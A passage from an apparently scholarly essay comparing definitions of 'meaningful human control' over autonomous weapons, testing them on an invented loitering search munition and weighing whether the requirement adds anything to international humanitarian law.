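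Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, thinks the power to intervene is not enough, since a user can have a kill switch and never touch it. He calls "meaningful" too vague to be of practical use, but he then describes two rival readings of it. One requires a human hand on the trigger, and the other counts an engineer's coding as a degree of control. He wants to replace "meaningful" with "mindful", which would require the user to be present, conscious and undistracted. His explanation makes clear that the user's control is what matters, but the new adjective alone would not, because an engineer can also be mindful. "Mindful" would also have borderline cases, since attention comes in degrees. His more useful suggestion is an interface that requires the user to check other sources for civilians near the target before approving an attack. Engineers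 could build and test that interface whichever adjective the treaty used.

Wood cites the philosopher Scott Robbins, who finds more possible readings by examining the phrase word by word. According to Robbins, "meaningful" may describe the control, the human (who would then need suitable training or capacities), or the things in life over which people ought to keep control. The human may be a designer, an operator, a government or a person whom the machine affects. They may control the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the settings in which the system is used. Robbins is arguing that the phrase is ambiguous, but he wants designers to consider more of the ways in which people can lose control and isn't trying to find the one true meaning.

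Not all of these readings cause trouble in the weapons debate. Wood replies that the participants mostly share an understanding that "meaningful" describes the control. That rules out the more exotic readings but does not decide between the operator and the designer. Even the shared reading is slightly ambiguous. Article 36 defended the adjective in 2016 partly on the grounds, as Crootof quotes it, that "meaningful" implies "human meaning" and not something administrative or technical. That moral idea goes further than "more than nominal".

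Ambiguity is the easiest of the four faults to fix by redrafting. Restoring the original words "over individual attacks" would remove much of it. States may not want to restore them, because once the text specifies one meaning, the governments that had the other in mind will see that they never agreed.

### What the phrase leaves out

When engineers complain that meaningful human control is vague, they usually mean that it lacks detail. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists three criticisms that others have made of the concept, which are that it is ill-defined, ignores the operational context and gives no concrete guidance for design. The paper deals with automated vehicles and hiring software, but a weapons engineer would recognise its questions, such as who the relevant human is in a given situation, and whether the system has to recognise if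 that person understands it properly or a training protocol is enough. Engineers elsewhere have since given their own answers, and *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes many that seem to diverge.

Some gaps are easy to fill without changing the meaning of "control". A drafter could add, for example, that the operator must see an image of the target at least 20 seconds before impact (again an invented figure). Other additions look like details but choose between rival senses of the phrase. If the drafter writes that the operator must approve every strike, the text excludes control by veto and control by prior limits, and states that had a different sense in mind will resist it.

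Filling gaps also tends to introduce new vague terms, though narrower ones. Crootof predicts that states adopting a definition from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, would stop arguing about "meaningful" and start arguing about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training". She considers this progress, though incomplete. She is probably right, because an examiner can test whether a crew has learned to recognise a radar but cannot test whether its control is "meaningful".

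### Does the phrase meet Gallie's conditions?

If meaningful human control is an essentially contested concept, no definition will end the argument about it. Gallie set seven conditions for such concepts, and the phrase clearly meets four of them. The concept must express approval of some achievement, and nobody calls control meaningful to criticise it. The achievement must have several parts, here including the operator's information, a deliberate human action and accountability. People must be able to weigh those parts differently, as when one reviewer cares most about the commander's knowledge at launch and another about the abort link. The concept must also be open to revision in unforeseen circumstances, such as those in cyber defence.

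Gallie also required each side to recognise that others contest its use of the concept and to defend its own use against theirs. That is true of campaigners and of scholars such as Wood, who argues that the phrase applies to weapons that nobody can stop after launch. It is less true of the United States and Russia, which both reject the phrase and so are not really competing over its proper use.

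The last two conditions are harder to meet. First, the rival users must trace the concept to an original exemplar whose authority they all accept, as democrats may look back to a shared tradition of popular revolution. Meaningful human control goes back to a British campaign document of 2013, and nobody accepts a particular weapon or battle as its model. Nearly everyone would accept Crootof's example of a well-trained person who approves everything the weapon does as a clear case of such control, but not as an achievement they are all trying to continue. Second, it must be plausible that continued competition between the users develops the exemplar's achievement in the best way. Holland Michel thinks the word has instead lost meaning the more states have fought over it. He may overstate this, because the lists of elements have become longer and more specific since 2013, but a longer list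 is weak evidence that the dispute has done any good.

So the concept is contested, but the case for calling it essentially contested is weak. Even if it were, drafters could still write usable rules. Election officials know who may vote and when the polls close, even though philosophers have never agreed on what democracy is.

### Objections that clearer words would not answer

Some criticism of meaningful human control has little to do with unclarity. Eggert states plainly that she takes the phrase to imply direct, real-time human control over life-and-death decisions. The search munition without its abort link fails that standard. Eggert questions whether such control solves the problems for which people recommend it.

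She considers three purposes that human control might serve. It might make a weapon comply with humanitarian law, but she argues that a lawful killing can still be morally wrong, for example when civilians die as a side effect of an attack in an unjust war. It might protect human dignity, since only people understand what it means to take a life. But people who understand this have committed atrocities, and machines feel no anger or wish for revenge. It might also ensure that somebody is responsible. She separates punishment, which requires a culpable person, from compensation for victims, which a state can owe even when no individual is to blame. So part of what people want from responsibility does not depend on having an operator in control. Even a perfectly precise definition of human control would not answer these objections, because they are not about vagueness.

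Crootof has a related worry about responsibility. An informed and properly trained operator might launch a well-tested weapon that does something unpredictable and kills civilians. The operator would have been in control by most definitions, but no one would be liable, because international criminal law requires wilful wrongdoing and nobody acted wilfully.

Crootof also shows that a fairly clear definition can be a bad one. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed in 2014 that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. The think tank whose definition she discusses observed that people have fought without perfect awareness since the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If the conditions applied to every attack, they would forbid many existing weapons,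 including some precise ones that spare civilians. Crootof therefore wants existing humanitarian law to serve as a minimum standard, and would reject any reading of "meaningful human control" that puts soldiers and civilians at greater risk for the sake of more human control.

### Measuring how far reviewers disagree

Claims that the phrase is hopelessly unclear, or clear enough, are partly predictions about how people would apply it, and those predictions can be tested. Two legal reviewers could separately read the same 50 written scenarios and judge whether the weapon in each is under meaningful human control. The following figures are invented.

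| | Second reviewer: yes | Second reviewer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First reviewer: no | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The reviewers agree on 35 scenarios out of 50, or 70 per cent. That sounds respectable, but two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. The first reviewer says yes to 60 per cent of the scenarios and the second to 50 per cent. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent and both would say no to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent, which makes 50 per cent agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

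κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At 0.40, the phrase guides the reviewers to some extent, but probably not enough for a state to let either of them decide alone whether a weapon enters service. With only 50 scenarios, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.65, so a real study would need more scenarios and more than two reviewers.

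Kappa also depends on the choice of scenarios. Fifty easy cases from the two extremes would produce a kappa near 1, while fifty searches lasting eight to twelve minutes would produce a very low one. Neither result would show how consistently people apply the phrase to the weapons that armed forces want to buy.

The 15 disagreements would be more informative than the kappa. If they cluster at middling search times, and the reviewers reverse some of their own answers a month later, vagueness is the likely cause. If one reviewer consistently accepts careful planning without an abort link and the other consistently rejects it, they are probably using different senses of "control". The organisers can test this by telling both which sense to use and repeating the exercise. If agreement improves once the scenarios specify what the operator sees and how reliable the link is, the reviewers had been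 making different assumptions about those details. If they still disagree after all this, and each can explain the other's reasoning, they differ over what control ought to be, and sharper wording won't help. In the invented table, the first reviewer looks more lenient, having approved 10 scenarios that the second rejected, while the second approved only 5 that the first rejected. But a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30 per cent of the time.

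No published study seems to have tried this with "meaningful human control". The nearest comparison is a study of proportionality. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues presented hypothetical attacks to experts in law and ethics and to military officers, who differed widely over how much harm to civilians was acceptable. The reviewers who judge "meaningful" should therefore also judge a second set of scenarios for "excessive" harm. Their kappa for "excessive" would be a baseline for their kappa for "meaningful".

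## Comparing the main definitions on one case

Reviewers in such an exercise would need a definition of meaningful human control to apply. There are at least seven, and in 2026 a group of researchers proposed replacing "control" with "command". Some people wrote their definitions to campaign for a treaty, others to describe how armed forces already use their weapons, and two philosophers to work out who is responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. Applying all the definitions to the search munition shows which differences are only in wording and which lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

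### What the commander has to know

Article 36 published its longer list of elements in 2016, to give states something to negotiate over. Human control, on this account, needs:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the weapon and the context of use
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
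- accountability to a certain standard

A reliable weapon is not prone to failure, and when it does fail, it avoids causing the harm its designers feared. A transparent weapon is one whose ordinary users can understand how it works. Different people may supply parts of the information, but someone must eventually combine them in one informed judgement. Accountability extends beyond the commander to those who build and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information. Each element must reach a sufficient level, which Article 36 did not specify.

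Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), started from existing practice. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, considered soldiers storming a building, pilots firing at aircraft they cannot see, ships launching torpedoes, and automatic defences against incoming rockets. They concluded that human control over weapons has three components:

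- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

A month later, CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) added that the testing should take place in a realistic operating environment. CNAS took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

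Under this definition, a pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the lawyers and staff officers who chose it, and each person answers for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre left open whether the control should apply to the rules of engagement, a particular attack or the weapon's design, so their definition is still ambiguous.

The two lists look similar, but they differ on whether people must be able to stop the weapon. Article 36 wrote that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary" if a system operates for a longer period. Horowitz and Scharre rejected any general requirement to abort, partly because it would rule out weapons that have long been in service. In their view, people have effective control over a missile they cannot recall if they know how it behaves and what its limits are.

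They looked for what existing uses of weapons have in common and assumed that people were already in control of all of them. The result describes accepted practice well, but it can't show that accepted practice involves enough control.

### Who picks the target

The roboticist Noel Sharkey approached the matter by asking how people and machines divide the work. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, use his five levels with slight changes:

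1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, and nobody takes part after that.

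The search munition is at level 4 because of its abort link. An engineer can work with this scale more easily than with "sufficient information", since each level implies a different interface. But the scale does not specify which level gives enough control. It also does not measure how much the operator understands, so an operator who approves every suggestion by reflex is still at level 3.

Amoroso and Tamburrini supply what the scale lacks by deriving three functions for the human from the ethical and legal objections to autonomous weapons. The human must prevent unlawful attacks when the machine errs, be someone who can be held accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. To perform these functions, operators need training and a system that gives them understandable information about its processing and its reasons for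 a proposed action.

They argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. A rule strict enough for a weapon searching for targets in a city would be too strict for a gun that shoots down missiles. So they propose "if-then" rules, in which the "if" part describes the mission, the place and the weapon's behaviour, and the "then" part fixes the level of control. The default is level 1 or 2. Level 3 may be enough for targets that people chose at the planning stage, or for targets of opportunity where a person has confirmed that there are no civilians. Level 4 may be enough for defending occupied sites and vehicles, as the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome do. Level 5 is never enough. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of more human control.

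A default with specific exceptions gives a legal reviewer much more to work with than the word "meaningful" does. But states would have to agree on each exception by consensus, and they could disagree about many of them.

### Limits on the weapon, the place and the operator

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They wanted to identify practical measures that states could turn into rules, standards or best practices. They recommend combining three types:

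- **Parameters of use:** limits on the weapon's targets, tasks, duration, area and effects, plus ways to deactivate it and make it fail safely
- **Environment:** using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates
- **Human-machine interaction:** letting the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary

The measures compensate for what the user cannot know in advance. Boulanin and colleagues argue that the user legally needs enough control to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack and to limit those effects as humanitarian law requires.

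Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre mostly treat the environment as something the commander must know about. Boulanin and colleagues' most useful addition is that the commander can also change it. For example, soldiers who close a road for half an hour give the commander more control over the search munition without changing the munition itself.

Campaigners divide the subject differently. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) describes its treaty proposal of November 2019 as reducing meaningful human control to three categories of components. Human Rights Watch prepared the proposal with a clinic at Harvard Law School. In a later review of a CCW meeting held in September 2020, Human Rights Watch used the same categories to sort what governments had asked for:

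- **Decision-making components:** people understand how the system works, what it might identify as a target, and the environment in which it may use force.
- **Technological components:** the system is predictable and reliable, passes relevant information to its operator, and allows a person to intervene after activation.
- **Operational components:** limits apply to time, space and targets.

Human Rights Watch wrote that none of these components is sufficient by itself and that each contributes to human control. A little later it called the technical components "necessary but not sufficient". A drafter would need to know which it meant. If the ability to intervene is necessary, a weapon without an abort link never meets the definition, but if that ability only contributes, strict limits on time and area might make up for its absence.

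An earlier Human Rights Watch paper (2016) defined meaningful human control more narrowly, as control over selecting and engaging targets. The search munition's operator has this control only in the sense that they can stop an attack, because they cannot choose which radar to attack.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, wanted a theory that engineers could derive requirements from. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they try to specify the kind of control that leaves somebody responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the purpose of such control as avoiding "responsibility gaps", in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system did.

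They begin with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, according to which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it is their own and responds reasonably well to reasons. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that they should help a person in the street and still be unable to leave the house, because their decision-making does not respond to the reason they recognise. But someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin.

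The same requirements extend to a mind acting through a machine. When a commander attacks with a munition, the munition is part of the process that leads to the strike, so that whole process must respond to reasons and belong to somebody.

To explain what responding to reasons involves, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick argued that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. An image classifier can perform well without meeting a similar condition. One learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

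The resulting condition is called **tracking**. A system under meaningful human control must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". It also has to respond to the relevant facts around it. For the search munition, this means roughly that two statements must be true across a wide range of situations:

- If there were a strong reason to hold fire, such as a clinic beside the radar, the system would hold fire.
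- If there were no such reason, it would attack.

The "system" here includes people and procedures. The munition's sensor need not recognise a clinic if the operator would see it and abort in time, or if the planners have chosen an area without clinics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody must still decide how reliably the system must respond.

The other condition, **tracing**, connects the outcome to a person. A drunk driver may be unable to act responsibly at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying a weapon must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

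Suppose the search munition's engineers know that its target profile also matches certain airport radars, but they assume the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but doesn't know about the radars. Tracing requires at least one person who both knows about the problem and accepts responsibility, so the munition is outside meaningful human control even though nobody meant any harm.

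Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike shortly before it happens. Control can come from planning, as supporters of existing NATO targeting procedures argue. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon, including its ability to comply with the law in the place where it would be used and the chance that the enemy would take it over.

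The theory implies that a commander who knows a weapon cannot comply with the law, and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, has meaningful human control over it. This sounds odd at first but seems right, because we could hardly convict the commander otherwise. However, it reveals a difficulty with the word "relevant". Here the relevant reasons are the commander's bad ones, while elsewhere in the paper they are the requirements of humanitarian law. The paper acknowledges that people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a system satisfies it, because they disagree about which norms it should follow. Some of the dispute over "meaningful" has therefore become a dispute over "relevant". The theory has still been productive, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later derived four engineering properties from it.

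### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace meaningful human control, which they define as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. They object that an enemy will jam the communications link that this oversight depends on, and that close supervision loses the speed that armed forces want from autonomy.

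Their alternative, meaningful human command, comes from mission command, a military philosophy in which commanders set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and let subordinates decide how to do the job. In their version, the subordinate can be a machine. They credit the term to Devitt, whose 2023 version relied on "advance control directives", bounded instructions modelled on those patients leave about their future medical care.

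In their worked example, a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through.

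That is sensible behaviour for an ambulance. A search munition behaving the same way would reach the end of its half-hour, lose contact with the operator, and keep searching because the commander obviously wanted the radar destroyed. But the commander judged the attack lawful on the assumption that it would end after 30 minutes. Hepworth and colleagues want firm guardrails and might well reject this extension of their example. They would then have to specify which limits a machine may exceed to follow the spirit of its orders and which it may never exceed.

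The new word may also be less necessary than they think. Their objections apply to definitions that require continuous supervision, but Horowitz and Scharre's definition and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's already permit a commander to launch a well-understood weapon within strict limits without supervising it afterward.

### The search munition under each definition

None of these authors has considered this invented munition, so the verdicts below come from applying their conditions to its original version, which includes the abort link.

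| Definition | Verdict | Condition that decides it | Facts still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Undecided | Whether the commander's information stays good enough for 30 minutes | Civilians and traffic in the area; how quickly the operator can stop an attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably yes | Whether the commander knows enough at launch to ensure a lawful attack | What the commander knows about the area; test results and training |
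| Sharkey's levels | Level 4, no verdict | Whether a supervisor can abort | Whether the link survives jamming, since without it the munition drops to level 5 |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | Nobody approves each strike, and the munition is not defending an occupied site | None that would change the verdict |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Undecided | Whether the user has reasonable certainty about the effects | Whether civilians are present and soldiers can keep them out |
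| Human Rights Watch | Undecided | Whether the operator understands the situation as it changes | What the link shows the operator |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Undecided | Whether munition and crew together would hold fire if civilians were near the radar | What they can detect; who understands the errors in the target profile |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Probably yes, as command | Whether the commander's orders set clear limits | What the munition does when it loses contact |

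Four of the eight verdicts are undecided, and they depend on much the same facts. If the area is a desert that soldiers have closed to civilians, the link resists jamming and carries live video, and a trained crew knows about the errors in the target profile, all four probably become "yes". If the area is instead a suburb and the link carries only the munition's position, all four probably become "no". Horowitz and Scharre's verdict probably does too, because no commander could ensure that such an attack was lawful. Most of the indecision therefore comes from missing details about the case, which a reviewer with the full file would have.

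Amoroso and Tamburrini would answer "no" in both versions. Even in the closed desert, they would require a person to approve each radar before the munition attacked it. States could agree on a new exception for weapons like this one, but the munition's loitering would count against an exception.

### Removing the abort link

Keep the closed desert, the trained crew and the known target profile, but suppose that nobody can contact the munition after launch.

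Horowitz and Scharre should still answer "yes", because they reject a general requirement that humans be able to abort an attack, and the commander still knows enough to judge this one lawful. Hepworth and colleagues should also accept the munition, since lost communications are a main reason for their proposal. On Sharkey's scale, the munition drops to level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider incompatible with meaningful human control in any circumstances. Reviewers using these definitions could agree on every fact about the munition and still disagree about whether to approve it.

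The other definitions are harder to apply. Article 36 thought that intervention may be necessary over "a longer period", but didn't say whether 30 minutes is long. Boulanin and colleagues want measures to be combined, so an empty desert might make up for the lack of a link. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, planners can make a supervisor unnecessary by excluding civilians. But they hold that a weapon attacking without supervision in an unstructured environment, such as a suburb, is outside meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's verdict depends on whether it regards the ability to intervene as necessary.

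If the operator gets three seconds' warning of each strike, the munition is still at level 4, but the operator hardly has time to override it through the abort link. Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirements for training and understandable information would help only if they also gave the operator time to think. The 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control addressed this gap by also requiring "sufficient time for deliberation", according to Horowitz and Scharre.

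### Making people the target

Now suppose that the original munition, with its abort link, searches for armed people instead of radars.

Most of the definitions keep the same conditions, but these become much harder to satisfy. A radar remains a military object for the whole half-hour, but a fighter may surrender or be wounded within seconds. A commander can't know at launch who will do so, and Horowitz and Scharre's "probably yes" becomes "probably no" unless the operator can see each person clearly. The tracking condition is also harder to satisfy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a weapon would have to distinguish civilians from civilians who appear to be taking part in armed resistance, which current systems cannot reliably do in a changing environment.

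Boulanin and colleagues write that ethics may demand additional constraints when a weapon targets people. Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots go further and propose prohibiting systems that use data such as weight, heat or sound to represent people. They argue that killing based on such data violates human dignity. Human Rights Watch counted at least 13 states that objected at the September 2020 meeting to using autonomous weapons against people.

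A different, hypothetical weapon shows that this disagreement is real. A gun covers a fenced strip between two armies, where no civilian can enter, and fires at any human-shaped heat source. A trained operator watches and can stop it in time if somebody surrenders. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions could permit this gun. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defending occupied sites might also cover it, although their examples are all defences against rockets, missiles and similar threats. Human Rights Watch would prohibit it however carefully the operator watched.

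The original search munition probably kills people too, because a lorry-mounted radar usually has a crew. The proposed prohibition would not apply, since the target profile describes the radar rather than its crew. Amoroso and Tamburrini require a moral agent to decide when property is at stake as well as life, so their answer is "no" whether the munition targets radars or people.

### Is the shared core large enough to draft from?

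Many of the differences are only in wording. Article 36 asks for "accurate information", Horowitz and Scharre for "sufficient information", Human Rights Watch for "situational awareness", and Boulanin and colleagues for "reasonable certainty". It is hard to imagine a commander who clearly meets one of these standards and clearly fails another. If nobody with authority over the attack knows that the munition may strike an airport radar, the attack fails all four standards and the tracing condition.

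In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Hepworth and colleagues draw on Ekelhof and on Musco Eklund (2020) to identify four characteristics common to existing definitions: operators have the training and information to make good decisions; they have the means and time to intervene; designers and testers have made the weapon predictable and reliable; and a framework of accountability covers the weapon from design to retirement.

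This comparison supports only three of these requirements: informed people must decide to use a weapon they understand, the weapon must have passed proper tests, and somebody must answer for the result. It doesn't support a general requirement to intervene, which Horowitz and Scharre expressly reject and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do without where other safeguards are good enough.

Scholars agree on enough to draft useful duties on information, training, testing and accountability. These duties would exclude nominal control and any weapon whose behaviour its users cannot foresee. But states may not agree, since the Group of Governmental Experts dropped predictability and reliability from its final text.

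The definitions share too little to support a prohibition that settles the difficult cases. Drafters would still have to decide whether a person must be able to stop the weapon, whether a person must approve each target, and whether the weapon may target people at all. More precise wording would only record what they decided. A treaty containing only what the definitions share would leave each government to decide whether it may launch the search munition without an abort link.

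## Checking what the requirement adds to existing humanitarian law

Some critics who call "meaningful human control" vague argue that states don't need it if it only restates international humanitarian law, and that nobody has explained how much more it requires if it goes beyond that law.

In 2024 the UN Secretary-General listed the elements that states considered necessary for meaningful human control. One is that people keep the ability to exercise judgment "to the extent required by international humanitarian law". In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, finds it unclear whether this means the existing rules or new ones for autonomous weapons. If it means the existing rules, this element doesn't show what the requirement would add to them.

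Another element on the list clearly goes further, because it requires people to be able to redefine or modify the system's objectives. The operator of the search munition can abort the search but can't give the munition a different target. No general rule of humanitarian law requires an attacker to be able to redirect a weapon after launch.

### The redundancy argument

Michael Schmitt, then head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, made the argument from existing law in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). The paper answered a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It appeared two months before Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control", so Schmitt was not responding to that phrase, but his reasoning applies to it as well as to the ban.

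Schmitt separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even against soldiers, whereas a rifle is lawful, although a soldier may commit a crime with it. Leaving aside treaties on particular weapons, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it causes unnecessary suffering, if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if its effects are uncontrollable.

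Autonomy does not put a weapon into any of these classes. Schmitt argues that even a system that cannot distinguish a military vehicle from a civilian one could be lawful, because some battlefields contain no civilians. His examples are an attack on tanks in a remote desert and the use of such a system from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. He compares it to the Scud missiles Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. They were too inaccurate to use lawfully against military targets in cities, but Iraq could have used them lawfully against troops in open desert.

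The other rules concern the attack, which is lawful under them if the attacker aims at a military objective, expects no excessive civilian harm and takes all feasible precautions, whether or not anyone supervises the weapon. If the attacker fails any of these duties, the attack is already unlawful. A separate control test would therefore either reach the same result or forbid an attack that the law permits.

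Schmitt also doubted that human involvement reliably protects civilians. His example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, uses the same disaster to support the opposite conclusion, blaming a recognition error in the ship's air-defence system that the crew trusted too readily. Schmitt's version has better support because he cites the official inquiry, which suggested that the crew had distorted accurate data under stress. But the computers were only reporting altitude, so the case doesn't show what an autonomous system would have done if left to decide whether the aircraft was hostile.

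Schmitt developed his position with Jeffrey Thurnher in *Out of the loop*, and others still defend similar views. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that critics misunderstand distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Kevin Heller says that he and his critics disagree about, among other things, the nature of humanitarian law itself.

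However, Schmitt's own account of lawful use involves a good deal of human control. Operators must decide how much doubt about a target should make the weapon hold fire. They must also be able to adjust how much civilian harm is allowed for a type of target, because the value of destroying a tank, for example, changes during a war. An attacker who could feasibly send a drone first to narrow down the enemy's location may not rely on the autonomous weapon alone.

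So the requirement looks redundant largely because the law, as Schmitt reads it, already requires people to do much of what campaigners want. This also weakens the complaint about vagueness, because a phrase that exactly restated the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions would be no vaguer than those duties.

### People must be able to foresee the effects

Supporters of the requirement can start from the same three articles of Additional Protocol I. Article 51 protects civilians and prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, Article 52 defines military objectives, and Article 57 requires precautions. Parts of Article 57 expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its December 2025 position paper, the ICRC argues that these people cannot delegate their legal judgments to a machine, and sets out what they need to know before they activate one.

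Commanders need to know what could trigger a weapon they use. Suppose a commander activates a weapon that attacks troop carriers, in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it too. The ICRC regards this as an indiscriminate attack. It reaches the same conclusion if the commander doesn't know which other objects might trigger the weapon, and compares using a weapon one does not understand to "blind firing".

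This condition restricts the choice of targets. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers is a military objective only during that use. A weapon that searches for utility trucks used by enemy troops might strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The search munition is easier to justify because an air-defence radar remains a military objective throughout the search.

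The ICRC also answers Moyes's question about the size of an "attack". It treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but holds that each one begins when a person activates the weapon. The commander therefore has to judge every possible strike at activation, the last moment when a human decision is certain. The ICRC finds support in a 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply when soldiers lay a mine, long before anyone steps on it. It acknowledges that views on this differ.

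This is a good reply to the view that the law regulates only results. But it establishes a duty to foresee and limit the weapon's effects, which doesn't require control after launch. An artillery crew can meet that duty without being able to recall a shell.

Another legal argument relies on responsibility. The European Society of International Law's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required* describes retaining human responsibility as the fundamental purpose of control over weapons. Responsibility in international law depends on who held power at the relevant time, and in criminal law it also depends on intention. A weapon that selects targets and makes legal judgments weakens the case against any individual.

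The resulting gap in criminal liability is a serious problem, but it doesn't prove that existing law requires human control, or that whoever launched the weapon broke the law of targeting. States could close the gap by adding a new duty of human control.

### Making the implied conditions explicit

Even if humanitarian law already implies some form of human control, stating the requirement explicitly may still be useful. The ICRC reports that states disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from the existing rules. A shared list of conditions could settle some of those disagreements, and designers would know what to build before a commander had to use the weapon.

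The law of war has dealt with loss of control over weapons before. The ICRC cites a 1907 convention on naval contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. The convention prohibited unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. An engineer could build this requirement into a mine and a tester could time it, so the drafters did not need a general theory of control.

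The 1996 mines protocol also turned a general concern for civilians into specific measures, including fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active. Attackers' existing duty to spare civilians did not make these measures redundant.

Article 57 also contains a general duty of "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. *Machine Learning Weapons* (Hua, 2020) considers meaningful human control together with this duty. The connection is promising because the duty doesn't obviously end when the commander launches the weapon. According to the ICRC, instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers must also do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A control requirement could specify what these duties require during the half-hour search, such as who monitors it and what they must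 be able to see.

National weapon reviews could produce some of the same detail. The ICRC believes that many of the limits it proposes should already follow from a rigorous review. But each state conducts its own reviews, so two careful reviewers could draw different conclusions from the same articles. An agreed list would at least give them the same conditions to check.

Spelling out a disputed implication of existing law changes the obligations of any state that had rejected it. A government that has always considered abort links optional will not accept that a treaty requiring one merely clarifies the law. Turkey was guarding against this kind of change when it insisted in September 2026 that the Group's text set no new standard.

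The ICRC acknowledged the opposite danger too in August 2026, when it welcomed the Group's draft but asked for additions so that the text would not "merely restate" humanitarian law. One addition was a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The chair's drafts of May and December 2025 contained this rule, but the July 2026 draft did not.

### Adding limits that the law lacks

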